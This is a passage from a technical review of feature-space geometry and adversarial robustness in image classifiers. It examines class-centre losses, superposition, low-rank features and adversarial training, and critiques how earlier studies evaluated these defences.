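Before these measurements, researchers had tried to build defences on separation. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that adversarial perturbations exist mainly because the features of different classes lie close together. They gave each of the $k$ classes a trainable centre $c_j$ and added this loss for each picture:

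$$\|\Phi(x)-c_y\|_2-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\|\Phi(x)-c_j\|_2+\|c_y-c_j\|_2\Big).$$

The first term pulls the features towards their own centre. The terms in the sum push them away from the other centres and push the centres apart. Mustafa and colleagues applied the loss at three depths of a 110-layer network, alongside the usual cross-entropy loss.

The loss has no lower limit. Suppose two classes have centres at 0 and 10 on a line, and a picture of the first class has its feature at 1. The loss is $1-(9+10)=-18$. Multiplying every position by ten lowers the loss to −180 but does not change which centre is nearest, so the network is no harder to attack.

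Mustafa and colleagues nearly identified what was missing. They considered the set of all features that an attacker can reach from a picture within the allowed radius, and let $\lambda$ be the greatest distance from the middle of this set to any feature in it. If pictures of different classes are more than $2\lambda$ apart in feature space, their sets cannot overlap, and a boundary between them is safe. This condition is sound, but $\lambda$ depends on how steep the feature map is, and their loss measures only the distances between unperturbed features. In the example of the two centres, multiplying the features by ten also multiplies $\lambda$ by ten.

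Their measurements nevertheless looked impressive. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.03, an ordinary network had 0.01% accuracy under PGD. Training with the new loss raised this to 27.2% without adversarial images, 42.5% with FGSM images and 46.7% with PGD images. Applying the loss at only the deepest of the three positions gave 13.6%, compared with 27.2% for all three.

The PGD attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the radius, so it could move at most one radius in total and could not cross from one side of the allowed region to the other. Mustafa and colleagues did check for gradient masking. They found that PGD succeeded more often than FGSM, white-box attacks more often than transferred ones, and attacks with larger radii more often than those with smaller radii. They also attacked the combined loss, including the trained centres, and accuracy under PGD fell by at most two percentage points.

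### Fixing the class centres in advance

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, removed the problem of unlimited scale. They chose the class centres before training, gave them all a length of 10, and placed them so that the smallest angle between any two was as large as possible. This is the arrangement found in neural collapse. The network then learns by minimising

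$$\tfrac12\,\|\Phi(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2,$$

where $\mu_y$ is now the fixed centre of the correct class, and it predicts the class with the nearest centre. For ten classes, the centres are 14.9 apart, so features exactly at their centre are 7.45 from the boundary.

Robust training seems to need more examples than ordinary training, and Pang and colleagues hoped that packing the features of a class tightly together would provide enough neighbours around each one. Packing the features together does not add training images, though. Two photographs of dogs may have almost identical features and still differ in most of their pixels, and training on one does not teach the network how to treat a slightly altered copy of the other.

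An ordinary network had 3.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, while a network with fixed centres had 24.8%. With centres of the same length in random directions, accuracy was 18.4%. When Pang and colleagues combined the new loss with adversarial training, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5% in one version and from 53.9% to 55.0% in another. The versions differed in whether the training attacks targeted a particular wrong class.

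Some of their other results should have raised doubts. When the radius was doubled to 16/255, the accuracy of one adversarially trained network fell from 47.8% to 16.0%, but that of the matching network with fixed centres fell only from 53.5% to 45.1%. The perturbations that fooled the network with fixed centres and no adversarial training had an average $\ell_2$ size of 0.17, closer to the ordinary network's 0.07 than to an adversarially trained network's 0.63.

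### What stronger attacks found

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the fixed-centre method as one of thirteen defences. They noticed that its highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. The gap is this large because the scores are negative squared distances and the squared distance between two centres is about 222. The probability of a wrong class is then around $e^{-222}$, or $10^{-96}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so an attack on the cross-entropy loss has almost no gradient to follow.

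Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then ignored the scores and minimised the squared distance from the features to each wrong centre in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a radius of 0.031.

Pang and colleagues described their attacks as adaptive because the attacks used the new loss instead of cross-entropy, but Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the original paper contained no adaptive analysis. Pang and colleagues' untargeted attack pushed the features away from the correct centre, which can leave the label unchanged. For example, features that point in the same direction as their centre but are twice as long are 10 units away from it and still get the right label. Pang and colleagues' targeted attack pulled the features towards a wrong centre, much as Tramèr and colleagues' did, but left accuracy at 26.6%. Tramèr and colleagues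 tried every wrong class, which probably explains much of the difference.

Croce and Hein tested both methods with AutoAttack. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent, with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for comparison. The fourth column gives the accuracy under one AutoAttack component alone, the improved version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss.

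| Method | Adversarial training | Published accuracy | Cross-entropy attack alone | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | Not stated | 32.32 | 8.16 | 0.28 |
| Pang and colleagues | No | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 |
| Pang and colleagues | Yes | 55.0 | 57.07 | 43.48 |
| Mądry and colleagues | Yes | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.04 |

The published figure for Mustafa and colleagues' network lies between the 27.2% they reported for training without attacked pictures and the 42.5% and 46.7% they reported for training with them. Croce and Hein do not state which kind of training the network had, but either way, almost none of the claimed robustness was real. The improved version of PGD, which takes 100 steps, uses momentum and adjusts its own step size, brought accuracy down to about 8% by itself, so the original attack had been too weak. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left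 accuracy at 33.91%. This is why the comparison with black-box attacks had not revealed a problem.

Two components of AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the network with fixed centres and no adversarial training to zero. A third, the cross-entropy attack, barely affected it, as expected from the rounding problem.

With adversarial training, the fixed-centre network was robust, but no more so than Mądry and colleagues' network. The two networks differ in size, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the centres helped a little. Pang and colleagues compared matching networks and found gains of 1.1 and 5.7 percentage points, but their evaluation overstated robust accuracy by 11.5 points. The centres also seem to have made the fixed-centre network harder to evaluate. Testing with the cross-entropy attack overestimated its robust accuracy by 13.6 points, compared with 0.7 points for Mądry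 and colleagues' network.

### A separate block of features for each class

The idea has since returned in new forms. Samanta and colleagues published Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR) in April 2026. They divide the feature coordinates into equal blocks, one for each class, and let $O_y$ be the coordinates outside the block of the correct class $y$. To the cross-entropy loss they add

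$$\frac{\lambda}{|O_y|}\sum_{j\in O_y}\Phi_j(x)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty, and they use $\lambda=3$. Suppose there are three classes with two coordinates each, and a picture of the first class has features $(3,\,1,\,0.5,\,0,\,0.2,\,0)$. The average square outside its block is $(0.25+0.04)/4=0.0725$, so the penalty is about 0.22. The features 3 and 1 cost nothing.

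The main experiments use a ResNet-18 with 512 features. With 100 classes, each block has only five features, and the remaining 12 belong to no class.

This block structure is closely related to neural collapse, although Samanta and colleagues present it as an alternative. If each class shrank to a single point in its own block, all at the same distance from the origin, subtracting the overall average would give the evenly spaced arrangement of neural collapse. The paper also attributes the method's robustness to each class having its own coordinates, but rotating all the features, and the rows of the last layer with them, would destroy the blocks without changing any score. The choice of coordinates may make the features easier to interpret, but it cannot by itself make a trained network harder to attack.

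The penalty reshaped the features. On CIFAR-100, the Fisher ratio, which divides the spread between classes by the spread within them, was 2.44 with CCAR and 0.77 without it. But the separation was incomplete. About 58% of the features were practically zero for a typical picture, which leaves around 215 active, although the block has room for only five.

### Wrong labels, noise and attacks

CCAR's largest gains came when many of the training labels were wrong. Samanta and colleagues replaced a share of the labels at random, trained the network, froze its features and fitted a new linear classifier to them. The table gives that classifier's accuracy in per cent. The contrastive method adds a loss that pulls together the features of two versions of the same picture and pushes them away from the features of other pictures.

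| Dataset | Wrong labels | Cross-entropy only | With contrastive loss | With CCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 74.46 | 75.65 | 75.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 70.97 | 74.94 | 75.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 52.74 | 72.34 | 74.21 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0% | 77.64 | 79.84 | 80.62 |
| ImageNet-100 | 40% | 76.20 | 79.34 | 80.52 |
| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 69.08 | 79.50 | 79.98 |

CCAR clearly beats plain cross-entropy, but the contrastive loss achieves most of that gain. Also, if the new classifier learned from correct labels, the figures measure how much information the features retain rather than how well the original network would have labelled pictures.

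When 90% of the labels are wrong, the penalty may help for reasons unrelated to its block structure. In the published algorithm, the penalty uses the same labels as the rest of the training, so it would penalise a picture's true block about 90% of the time and any other block about 99% of the time. That is close to a uniform penalty on large features, which could help simply by making wrong labels harder to memorise.

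Resistance to wrong labels also differs from adversarial robustness, because it is measured on unaltered test pictures. Samanta and colleagues therefore tested networks on perturbed ImageNet-100 pictures too. CCAR was consistently more accurate than the unregularised baseline under Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.2 and under FGSM at radii from 2/255 to 8/255. Under 20 steps of PGD, the two were about equally accurate.

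Even the gains under noise and FGSM are hard to interpret, because Samanta and colleagues trained these networks on data with 40% of the labels wrong. At that level, CCAR's features already scored 4.3 percentage points higher in the linear test on unperturbed images, so some of its lead under noise and FGSM may be the same advantage.

Samanta and colleagues think the FGSM result supports their theory that the attacker now needs a larger perturbation, but the PGD result contradicts this. Both attacks search the same region around each picture, so if PGD succeeds as often as before, the adversarial perturbations still exist and FGSM finds fewer of them. Samanta and colleagues accept that the new geometry does not resist iterative attacks, and suggest that it leaves the local curvature largely unchanged, though a steep feature map would explain the result just as well.

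### The "certified robustness" corollary

The paper also contains a corollary on "certified robustness". Write $h=\Phi(x)$ for the clean features and $w_c$ for the row of class $c$ in the last layer, and define

$$\tau_k = w_y^\top h \,/\, \|w_k-w_y\|_2$$

for each rival class $k$. Let $\tau$ be the smallest of these values.

The corollary states that if the clean features lie entirely within their block, no perturbation shorter than $\tau$ can cause a misclassification. Its proof starts from the condition for an error in favour of class $k$:

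$$(w_k-w_y)^\top(h+\delta)>0.$$

This line contains the mistake noted earlier. It adds the perturbation to the features, which gives $\Phi(x)+\delta$ instead of $\Phi(x+\delta)$. In a network with 784 pixels and 512 features, a perturbation of the input has 784 entries and a perturbation of the features has 512, so the same $\delta$ cannot be used for both.

The next step assumes that $w_k^\top h=0$, which reduces the condition to

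$$(w_k-w_y)^\top\delta>w_y^\top h.$$

This holds if the clean features stay within their block and each row of the last layer stays within its own. Samanta and colleagues argue that weight decay will remove any part of a row outside its block, because features that are always zero there produce no gradient for those weights. In their trained networks, though, many features outside the block were not zero. In the earlier example with features $(3,1)$ and rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, dropping $w_k^\top h$ gives a distance to the boundary of 2.12 instead of the true 1.41. This error is easy to avoid by keeping the term and including the constants of the last layer, if it has any.

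The proof then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|w_k-w_y\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\;\ge\;(w_k-w_y)^\top\delta,$$

and divides by $\|w_k-w_y\|_2$ to conclude that a successful perturbation must be longer than $\tau$. Both operations are valid, but neither depends on CCAR. With the missing term restored, $\tau$ is the ordinary distance from the features to the nearest boundary, and the same argument works for any network with a linear last layer.

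A related theorem in the paper says how much of the perturbation must fall in the rival's block, which the researchers call a forbidden subspace:

$$\|\delta_k\|_2>\frac{w_y^\top h+w_y^\top\delta_y}{\|w_k\|_2}.$$

Here $\delta_k$ and $\delta_y$ are the parts of the perturbation in the blocks of the rival and correct classes. The attacker controls $\delta_y$, which also appears on the right-hand side. If $w_y^\top h=3$ and the attacker chooses $\delta_y$ so that $w_y^\top\delta_y=-2.9$, the numerator falls to 0.1. The attacker can therefore erase evidence for the correct class instead of adding most of the evidence otherwise needed for a wrong one. This contradicts the conclusion of Samanta and colleagues that an attacker must put significant energy into the rival's block. The supposedly safe empty region between the blocks includes points where all the scores are almost equal.

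The earlier bound would give a certified radius for pictures of $\tau/M_R$, where $\tau$ is the corrected value and $M_R$ is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian within distance $R$, as long as the attack stays within that distance. For $\tau=1.41$, the radius is 0.14 if $M_R$ is 10, but only 0.0014 if $M_R$ is 1,000. CCAR does not limit $M_R$, so the corollary guarantees nothing about changes to the input.

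Combining CCAR with a 1-Lipschitz feature map would supply the missing limit, and the corrected $\tau$ would then be a certified radius. But such a map cannot place the features of two pictures further apart than the pictures themselves, so the penalty could only influence how the network uses that distance.

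## Overlapping features and superposition

Class-separation methods deal with only one direction per class. A network also has to represent edges, textures, parts of objects and much else, and it may not have enough dimensions to give each a perpendicular direction. Some researchers suspect that the resulting overlaps are a major cause of adversarial vulnerability. If they are right, a network with less overlap between its features should be harder to fool.

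### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. In this line of work, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout, and the network represents it by a direction in feature space instead of a single coordinate. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length 1, the layer's output is $h=\sum_i x_i w_i$. A later layer can read the feature back by measuring how far $h$ points along $w_i$:

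$$w_i^\top h = x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} x_j\,(w_i^\top w_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular to each other, but an $m$-dimensional space can contain at most $m$ such directions.

A network can often tolerate interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any two have an inner product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the three strengths exactly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and $h=0$, the same as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are zero on most inputs.

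Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Some of the interference in a pentagon is positive, so the ReLU alone does not remove it. A negative bias $b$ can suppress it if it is small enough.

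### How overlap amplifies a small change

Suppose a layer with 20 dimensions holds 100 features, whose directions all have length 1 and spread evenly through the space. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a tight frame. It satisfies $WW^\top = \tfrac{100}{20}I = 5I$, so the squared overlaps between any one direction and all 100, including itself, add up to

$$\sum_j (w_i^\top w_j)^2 = w_i^\top W W^\top w_i = 5.$$

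The direction's overlap with itself contributes 1, and the other 99 directions together contribute 4, so a typical overlap is about 0.2 in size. According to a bound in Shi and colleagues' survey, no other arrangement of 100 such directions in 20 dimensions has a smaller average.

An attacker now adds a perturbation of length 0.1 to the vector of feature strengths. The readout of feature $i$ weights each feature's strength by its overlap with $w_i$, and the vector of these overlaps has length $\sqrt5$. The readout can therefore shift by at most $0.1\times\sqrt5\approx0.22$, compared with 0.1 if no features overlapped.

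The best nudge is hard to spot because it changes feature $i$ by only 0.045 and each of the other 99 features by about 0.009. Together, though, the changes to those 99 features account for 0.18 of the 0.22 shift, and without overlap they would have no effect.

A bias large enough to remove ordinary interference may fail against this attack. Suppose the bias is −0.2. An unrelated feature with a strength of 0.5 typically shifts the readout by about 0.1, which the bias and ReLU remove. The attacker's nudge is only a fifth as long, but its many small effects all act in the same direction and add up to 0.22, which is more than the bias subtracts.

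Still, having five times as many features as dimensions makes a readout only 2.2 times as sensitive. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the effect compounds from layer to layer. Ten layers like this one could amplify a perturbation by a factor of up to about 3,100, but only if each layer's most sensitive directions lined up with those of the next. The example also expresses the nudge as a change in feature strengths, so predicting the effect of a change in pixels would require the Jacobian relating feature strengths to pixels.

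### Superposition and vulnerability in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Gradient attacks worked poorly when the features were very sparse, because the ReLUs were off about 99% of the time and passed back no gradient. The researchers therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the overlaps between features and used whichever did the most damage. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues noted that more training data might not help, since superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

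Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments, using 100 features and 20 dimensions as in the example above. They trained 30 networks on inputs of increasing sparsity and attacked each with a little random noise followed by one gradient step. Networks trained on sparser inputs had more superposition and were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis did not explain the dip. One possible reason is that opposite directions have only negative overlap, so raising one feature cannot falsely activate the other.

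This is evidence that superposition causes vulnerability, but sparsity is an imperfect control because changing it also changes the inputs on which the networks are tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks with more superposition look safer, which would hide the effect rather than create it. The close match between vulnerability and features per dimension is also less surprising given the tight-frame example, where the squared shift in a readout is proportional to the number of features per dimension.

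In the reverse experiment, they adversarially trained networks at a fixed level of sparsity, which made the networks less vulnerable and lowered the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same effect, but could eliminate superposition completely only by training on attacks 80% as long as the input.

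Many of Gorton and Lewis's adversarially trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis think that some arrangements of overlapping features make a network less vulnerable to attack than others. Adversarial training may also protect these networks in ways unrelated to superposition. The networks may also be less robust than they appear, because they were tested with the same kind of one-step attack they were trained on.

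### Looking for superposition in real networks

Researchers know what the features are in a toy network, but they have to estimate them in a trained image classifier, often with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions and reconstructs each output of a layer as a combination of a few of them.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and the others with adversarial training at $\ell_2$ radii of 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 directions for each reconstruction. With the same number of directions, they reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

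They could not think of another explanation, but one possibility is that adversarial training leaves a layer's outputs varying in fewer independent directions. If the outputs all lay close to an eight-dimensional subspace, eight well-chosen directions could reconstruct them almost perfectly, however much the underlying features overlapped. Shi and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested for such confounding factors.

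Attacked images activated more of the autoencoder's directions than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 directions were active for clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD. The superposition hypothesis predicts this increase, since an attack should work by activating many interfering features at once. But the comparison did not include random noise, and an autoencoder may need more directions for any unfamiliar input.

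Gorton and Lewis showed that adversarial training changes an indirect measure of superposition. They had no way to alter superposition in a real network, so they could not show that reducing it makes an image classifier robust.

A different measure gave less consistent results. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated an effective number of features from how evenly the autoencoder's directions share the total activation. Four directions with equal shares count as four features, while one direction with 97% and three with 1% each count as about 1.2. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced this number by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. The increase is evidence against the idea that robustness always requires less superposition, but it is not decisive either, because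 the count depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's features.

Even where superposition falls, the drop may be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes networks abandon non-robust features, which are useful for prediction but easy for an attacker to change. The network then has fewer features to represent, so they overlap less. On this account, the network could become robust because it stopped relying on features that an attacker can easily change.

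### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which they could calculate the best attack exactly. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$ and computes a score for each of $k$ classes. If $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions have to overlap.

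To push an input from class $j$ to class $k$, an attacker needs to raise $z_k-z_j$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by $(w_k-w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta$, so the best perturbation of a given length is

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

In the trained networks, the inputs for a class entered the bottleneck in roughly the same direction that the last layer used to score that class. Under the formula, the evidence for each class therefore changes in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with $w_k-w_j$.

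For example, let three classes have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. An input contains 0.3, 0.5 and 0 units of evidence for these classes, so the correct label is class 2. The scores are 0.3, 0.5 and −0.14, so the network classifies the input correctly. The most efficient way for an attacker to make it choose class 1 is to change the three amounts of evidence in the proportions 1, −1 and $\sqrt2$. The largest change is to the evidence for class 3, which is neither the correct class nor the attacker's target. A perturbation of length 0.11 changes the evidence to about 0.355, 0.445 and 0.078. Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the scores are now 0.41, 0.39 and 0.01, so the network chooses class 1.

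PGD's perturbations were close to this formula. Their average cosine similarity to the predicted direction was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30, while random directions scored about 0. This is expected in a linear network, since PGD follows the gradient. As Shi and colleagues note, the formula gives the best attack on any linear classifier of this kind, so the match does not by itself prove that superposition causes the vulnerability. Superposition adds the part of the attack that acts through unrelated classes. When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction perpendicular to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

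Overlaps also explain why some attacks transfer from one network to another. Rotating all the directions in the bottleneck together preserves every overlap and therefore the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights. With independent inputs, each network arranged its classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. When the correlations followed a fixed cycle through all the classes, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

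They then removed the bottleneck by setting $m=k$. The class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. This is partly because they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction without changing the correct label. A network that adds up the evidence for each class without interference always picks the class with the most evidence, so an attacker can change its prediction only by changing the correct label. Images are different because nobody can write down the exact rule that connects pixels to labels, and removing overlap does not reveal that rule.

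The next table gives robust accuracy on this task, in per cent, at a radius of 0.2.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Both the number of classes and the overlap increase along a row, and having more classes may reduce the leading class's margin over the others. But the number of classes does not explain the whole pattern, since robust accuracy was 87.2% with 10 classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% with 8 classes in two dimensions.

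### Less overlap in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues next tested vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a grid of small patches. They inserted a narrow linear layer just before the final layer and varied its width. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered the score of every class other than the original and the target. They compared these changes with the ones predicted from the overlaps between class directions. In one attack that made the network classify a truck as a car, the perturbation also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship.

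The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Width of the bottleneck | Average overlap | Correlation with predicted pattern | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

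Widening the bottleneck reduced the average overlap by a factor of five but raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. Clean accuracy rose much more, so the attack fooled a larger share of the correctly classified pictures, about 85% at width 10 compared with 80% at width 2. The attack radius was also only a quarter of the usual one. Less overlap between the classes did not make the networks harder to fool, but it made the attacks' effects on unrelated classes less predictable.

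Stevinson and colleagues instead conclude from the same figures that adversarial vulnerability is not simply a result of low capacity. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on pictures with ordinary corruptions, such as blur, fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, much as clean accuracy did, while robust accuracy stayed almost constant. Their conclusion seems right, but if overlap between the classes were the main cause of vulnerability in these networks, robust accuracy should have risen substantially as the overlap fell.

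The fall in correlation from 0.89 to 0.16 also needs careful interpretation. In two dimensions, an attack has few ways to move the features towards the target class, so the results will almost inevitably show some agreement with the predicted pattern. When ten class directions are equally spaced, as in neural collapse, each unrelated class overlaps equally with the original class and the target, so the predicted effect on every unrelated class is zero and there is no pattern to match.

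The results in the previous section are consistent with the robust accuracies. PGD reduced the accuracy of networks with equally spaced classes to zero, and putting each class in its own perpendicular block of features did not improve resistance to it either.

None of this rules out superposition as a cause of vulnerability in image classifiers. The bottleneck controls the overlap between the ten class directions at the end of the network, but features in earlier layers may still overlap heavily. An attacker could exploit that earlier overlap to corrupt the representation before it reaches the last layer. Testing this would require reducing the overlap in the hidden layers of a trained classifier, without a large loss of clean accuracy, and then attacking it again.

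Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, and they expect superposition to matter most in networks with limited capacity. Elhage and colleagues were also hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to real adversarial examples, because other convincing explanations do not involve it.

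### Weight decay and low-rank features

A network can use only a few of its available dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384-dimensional features and no bottleneck, then measured the features' effective dimension, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of their variation. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the effective dimension from 29 to 6. Over the same range, the correlation between the attacks and the predicted interference pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

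They conclude that ordinary regularisation may unintentionally create adversarial vulnerabilities. But they do not report robust accuracy for these networks, and the bottleneck experiment shows that the correlation can change greatly while robust accuracy hardly moves. Much of the increase in correlation also came before the class directions had to overlap more. Ten equally spaced classes fit into nine dimensions, and the correlation had already reached 0.68 at an effective dimension of nine.

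*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* gives better evidence that low rank is harmful, because Barsbey and colleagues measured robust accuracy. A layer is easy to compress if a few neurons or singular values dominate it, because removing the rest barely changes its output. Concentrating a matrix's weights in fewer directions raises its spectral norm if the sum of squared weights stays the same.

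To isolate this effect, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. They penalised the sum of the hidden layer's singular values, which drives the smaller ones towards zero, and rescaled the weights after every update to keep the sum of their squares fixed. As the penalty grew, robust accuracy fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant singular directions and moved the features further relative to their original length.

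The pattern held for a ResNet18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 when training concentrated the weights in fewer neurons. The main attack was AutoPGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, so the result does not depend on a badly chosen step size. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy overall, but the more compressible networks were still less robust. Barsbey and colleagues also trained feature maps on CIFAR-100, froze them, and fitted a new last layer for CIFAR-10. The feature maps that were easier to compress again gave less robust classifiers.

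Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many pictures. Increasing the size of all the weights made individual pictures easier to attack but did not make the network more vulnerable to universal perturbations. This is consistent with compression creating a few sensitive directions that nearly every picture shares.

Weight decay and spectral penalties both restrain the weights, but in different ways, so these results need not conflict with the case for penalising large singular values. A spectral penalty reduces the largest singular value until it equals the second largest, which tends to spread a layer's response over more directions. Weight decay shrinks all the weights and can also remove weak directions during training. On two successive linear layers, for instance, it acts like a penalty on the sum of the singular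 values of their product.

In the tight-frame example, the matrix $W$ of 100 directions in 20 dimensions has 20 singular values, all equal to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. If training squeezed the same directions into 10 dimensions and spread them evenly, $W$ would have 10 singular values of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, and the largest shift from a nudge of 0.1 would rise from 0.22 to 0.32. For feature directions of fixed length, lower rank therefore comes with greater overlap and a larger spectral norm.

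They can diverge when the length changes, so the same regularisation can both help and harm robustness. Barsbey and colleagues observed this with group lasso, a standard penalty that switches off whole neurons. It made the weights smaller, which should improve robustness, but also concentrated them in fewer neurons. Eventually the effect of concentration outweighed that of smaller weights, and the networks became less robust. Weight decay might involve a similar trade-off, but Stevinson and colleagues' experiment lacks the robust accuracies needed to tell which effect is larger.

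The rescaling loophole in spectral penalties applies here too. Dividing all 100 directions by $\sqrt5$ would lower the spectral norm to 1, but it would shrink each feature's signal and the interference from other features in the same proportion.

The singular values alone do not determine which classes are at risk. In the three-class example, replacing the third direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ with $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ leaves the singular values at $\sqrt2$ and 1. But an attacker who wants to turn class 2 into class 1 can no longer make use of the third class, and the most that a perturbation of length 1 can add to the difference in scores falls from 2 to 1.41. A limit on the largest singular value caps this increase at 2 for both arrangements, and the overlaps determine how close each pair of classes comes to the cap.

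## What adversarial training does to the feature space

Most of the methods described so far shape the feature space in the hope of making the network robust. Adversarial training instead trains the network on adversarial examples, without prescribing how its features should be arranged. Comparing features before and after this training can show which geometric properties accompany robustness. Lower superposition seems to be one of them, at least in some layers. Recent experiments have also measured how far attacks move features and tested whether controlling the geometry during adversarial training brings any further benefit.

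### How far attacked features move

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Each network had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons. They trained three networks only on clean images and the other 45 on attacked images, with three networks for each combination of three attacks and five perturbation sizes.

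All three attacks take a single step based on the gradient of the loss, but they scale it differently:

- FGSM changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$, using only the sign of the gradient.
- The $\ell_2$ attack rescales the gradient to length $\varepsilon$.
- The attack labelled $\ell_\infty$ rescales the gradient so that its largest entry is $\varepsilon$.

With a gradient of $(1,\ 0.1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, FGSM changes the two pixels by $(0.1,\ 0.1)$, while the $\ell_\infty$ attack changes them by $(0.1,\ 0.01)$. Both perturbations have an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.1, but the second is shorter and does less damage.

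Ismalej and colleagues attacked 1,000 test pictures and examined their features in the 64-neuron layer. Their main measure, normalised displacement, is the average distance between a picture's clean and attacked features, divided by the median distance between two clean pictures. The division corrects for changes in the scale of the feature space, which training can cause. At the second-highest budget, for example, FGSM training reduced the median distance between clean pictures from about 31 to 23. A second measure, neighbour recovery, is the share of attacked pictures whose clean version is among their ten nearest clean pictures.

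Ismalej and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy and feature stability can rank the same defences in opposite ways. The networks trained on the $\ell_\infty$ attack did best on robust accuracy, the usual standard. At the highest budget, their accuracy fell by 17.3 percentage points under the attack they had trained on, compared with 32.6 points for the FGSM-trained networks and 39.8 for the $\ell_2$-trained ones. But averaged over all three attacks, their features moved the most, with a displacement of 0.233, and their neighbour recovery was the worst, at 0.30.

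Adversarial training made the features more stable overall. In all 45 combinations of training attack, test attack and budget, the adversarially trained networks had no larger displacement than the undefended ones.

### Why the rankings disagree

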